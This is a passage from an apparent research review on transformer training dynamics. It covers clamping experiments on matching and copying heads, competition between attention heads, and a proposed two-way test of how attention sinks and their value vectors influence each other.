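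A fair way to test whether one part helps another is to compare the second part's growth in clamped and normal training. A faster drop in the loss isn't enough evidence, because a clamped network also has less to learn. Singh and colleagues made this comparison for copying. To measure copying in normal training, they took saved versions of the network, gave each one perfect matching, and measured the remaining loss. Copying improved abruptly in normal training, but smoothly from the start when they clamped layer 1 and matching throughout. This is good evidence that the lack of matching holds copying back.

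The paper doesn't report the same comparison for matching with copying clamped. The short plateau and quick drop suggest that copying helps matching too, but the evidence for this direction is less complete.

They also varied the strength of the clamp on matching, and copying developed faster the more the clamped head favoured the right label. When they made the head attend only to the wrong label, the network still solved the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. What one part does during training can therefore change both what another part learns and how soon.

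The way a component is clamped during training can affect how fast the rest of the network learns. When Singh and colleagues fixed the layer-1 weights at those of a finished network, layer 2 learned much faster if that network had started from the same random weights as the one being trained. They think this is because layer 2 has to read from the directions that layer 1 writes to, so they clamped activations instead of weights. Forcing every layer-1 head to attend to the previous token made learning much slower, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

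Looking at the parts separately also helped explain delays in the full network's abrupt improvement. Adding more kinds of characters slowed only the learning of matching, and adding more possible labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delayed the full network's improvement.

### Competition between heads

Heads in the same layer can't affect each other in a forward pass, but Singh and colleagues found signs that they do during training. Each of the eight heads in layer 2 could learn the task when the researchers switched off the others from the start, but took longer than the full network. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was also the first to develop in the full network. Head 1 developed second in the full network but was the third slowest alone, so the other heads may have changed the order.

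One possible explanation is that later heads learn what earlier ones still get wrong, as in the example with a + b. This fits the finding that head 3 made more mistakes than usual when copying two of the labels, while heads 1 and 5 copied those labels almost perfectly. But the other heads did no better than usual on the sequences that head 3 got wrong. Training head 3 with one other head at a time also failed to reproduce the order from the full network. Singh and colleagues consider the question open.

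Fu and colleagues describe another kind of competition, in which a few heads become dominant early and then receive most of the updates. In all the language models they trained, which had up to 2 billion parameters, the difference between active and inactive heads grew during training and then levelled off. A plausible mechanism is that a head giving 95% of its attention to a sink has only 5% left for all other tokens, so their value vectors receive little gradient from it.

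Adding a penalty for unequal use of the attention heads made their use more equal and raised average benchmark scores by 0.15 to 1.4 percentage points. This shows that training can produce a more balanced network, but not that early dominance causes later dominance. To test for that causal link, one could hold a head's attention on the sink at a high level early in training, choosing a head that would otherwise become dominant, then release it and check whether another head has permanently replaced it.

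### A two-way test for attention sinks

The same approach could test the sink and its value in both directions. Researchers would train a network normally and record the first token's attention weight and value over time. They would then train it twice more from the same random weights, clamping one quantity each time and comparing the growth of the other with normal training. The possible explanations predict different results:

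| Explanation | Attention, with the value clamped at its starting vector | Value, with attention clamped low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each affects the other | Grows less | Shrinks less |
| Only attention affects the value | Grows as usual | Shrinks less |
| Only the value affects attention | Grows less | Shrinks as usual |
| A common cause affects both | Grows as usual | Shrinks as usual |

The experiment needs to clamp the whole value vector, not just its length, because Guo and colleagues' theory implies that a long vector can be harmless if it points in the right direction, and training could otherwise turn it that way. Further runs could clamp the value at 0, which should make attention grow sooner if small values increase it. Others could clamp attention at a high level, which should make the value shrink sooner.

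The result for low attention is largely predictable, because a low attention weight directly reduces the gradient that reaches the value. It is less certain whether a smaller value makes attention grow faster in a real network, so the run that clamps the value would be more informative.

Effects in both directions don't prove that a change in one component feeds back to it through the other. To test this, researchers could raise the attention score on the first token for a few hundred steps early in training, then stop and see whether the score stays above its level in normal training. If it stays higher only when the value is free to change, the increase has fed back to the score through the value.
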